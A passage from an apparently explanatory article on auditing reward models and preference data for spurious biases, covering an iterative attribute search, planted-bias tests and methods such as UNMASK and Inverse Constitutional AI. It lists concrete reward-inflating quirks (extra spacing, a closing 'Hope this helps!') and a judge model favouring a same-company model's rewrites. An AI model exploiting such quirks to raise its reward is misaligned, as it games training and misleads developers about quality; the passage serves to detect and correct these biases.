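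2. **Propose attributes.** A language model read several answers to the same prompt with their scores and suggested features that separated them. The team reversed the scores and asked what the low-scoring answers had in common, so that the model would look for faults. They didn't mention reward model biases, in case it simply repeated the known ones.
3. **Rewrite and test.** After merging similar suggestions, they had a language model add each attribute to existing answers with as few other changes as possible. They measured the change in reward and the judge's preference.
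4. **Vary the best candidates.** They kept the attributes that best combined a high reward with a low opinion from the judge, asked a language model for four variations of each, and repeated the test for five rounds.
5. **Validate.** They tested the survivors on new prompts with three rewriting models, adjusted for the number of attributes tested, and removed duplicates by hand.

The search took several rounds to reach the triple-space attribute. It began with "minor spelling or typographical errors" because one sampled answer contained a typo. These errors lowered the reward, and the next variation, repeated words, lowered it further. Extra spacing between words then raised it by 0.91, and triple spaces followed. A search that tested only its initial suggestions would probably have discarded typos and never reached extra spacing. In a comparison with the same total number of candidates,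 five rounds found more and stronger biases than three, and three did better than one, but the team ran each version only once.

To see what the search misses, the researchers planted three biases: preferences for openings such as "Sure", for headings and for lists. The language model often suggested the right attribute even when random noise in the rewards was much larger than the planted effect. It did worse when very few or nearly all of the sampled answers had the attribute. If every answer shares a feature, the model has nothing to compare, so the search can miss habits that all current language models have. The search found biases in only 7 of the 20 topics. It covered only one reward model, mainly because of the cost of the judge.

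*RewardExplainer* (2026) combines the search for biases with a correction. It derived six candidate biases from 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model, then built training pairs by adding each bias to rejected answers, much as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* did. A sample this small can miss rare biases. An attribute that appears in 1% of answers has a 37% chance of being absent from all 100 answers.

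Two other methods look for biases in the labels instead of in a reward model. *UNMASK* (2026) searched for features that predict the preferred answer in RewardBench 2 and found length and formatting without being told to look for them. On safety questions, the strongest predictor was an apologetic refusal, with an odds ratio of 161. This may not be a bias, since refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request.

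*Inverse Constitutional AI*, by Findeis and colleagues (2025), turns preference pairs into a short list of written principles. A language model suggests principles that could explain the raters' choices, and the method merges similar ones and keeps those that best reproduce the labels. If all the raters favour confident answers, a principle such as "choose the more confident answer" can appear on the list. The list can therefore reveal a bias that all the raters share, but it doesn't show which principles are mistaken.

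### The judge's own biases

The audit flags an attribute only if the judge prefers answers without it. If both the judge and the reward model favour confident answers, the judge chooses the confident version more than half the time and the search discards the attribute. This is a serious limitation, because the judge is a language model that was trained partly on human preferences and may share the reward model's biases.

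The condition also excludes attributes that make no difference to quality. Ending answers to programming questions with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9. The phrase had a win rate of exactly 50% with the judge, so it didn't count as a bias, even though a harmless phrase that raises the reward is a clear example of a spurious attribute. With β = 0.2, a gain of 0.9 multiplies the odds of the phrase by about 90. Developers should therefore also review attributes that raise the reward but don't affect the judge's preference.

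The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, may itself be biased. For 11 of the 17 attributes, it was more favourable to versions rewritten by Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from the same company, than to those from either of the other two rewriters. Claude Haiku may have made gentler changes, but the judge may also prefer a familiar style. In five cases, its preference reversed depending on which model did the rewriting. Using judges from several companies would expose such differences, but not biases they all learned from similar data.

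### Evidence from outside the preferences

To identify a bias that the raters and the judge share, a developer needs evidence of quality that doesn't depend on their opinions. Questions with known answers are the cheapest source. Suppose raters who don't know the facts compare pairs of equally wrong answers, one confident and one hedged. The hedged answer is better because it is less likely to mislead. If the raters choose the confident answer 67% of the time, they are overvaluing confidence. A sample of 200 pairs is enough to measure that rate to within about 7 percentage points.

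A check of this kind revealed the damage from the length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tested. Such checks are less useful for essays or personal advice, which often have no correct answer. The developer can still check individual claims in those answers, but has to assume that raters who overvalue confidence on factual questions do so there too.

Giving raters more time can reveal biases that come from haste. Suppose raters who have two minutes choose the longer answer 67% of the time, and raters who have twenty minutes and can look things up choose it 57% of the time. The log-odds of choosing the longer answer fall from 0.7 to about 0.3, which suggests that at least 0.4 of the original preference came from rushed judgement. The remaining 0.3 could be justified or a bias that more time doesn't remove.

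Raters with different backgrounds help find an unlisted bias if at least one group lacks it. The theorem by Ng and colleagues also requires this. For medical answers, a developer might ask patients and pharmacists to judge the same pairs and look for attributes on which the groups differ. Any such attribute is a possible bias to investigate, but the difference doesn't show which group is right.

Delayed outcomes depend least on anyone's impression of the answer. For a customer-support assistant, the developer could record whether the customer returns with the same problem within a week. The assistant should choose at random between the two kinds of answer. Otherwise, one kind might look better only because it was given more often for easy problems. Such tests are slow and need many customers. If 20% of customers normally return, detecting a fall to 18% takes about 6,000 customers in each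 group. Customers who give up don't return either, so the developer should also ask a sample of customers whether the answer solved their problem.
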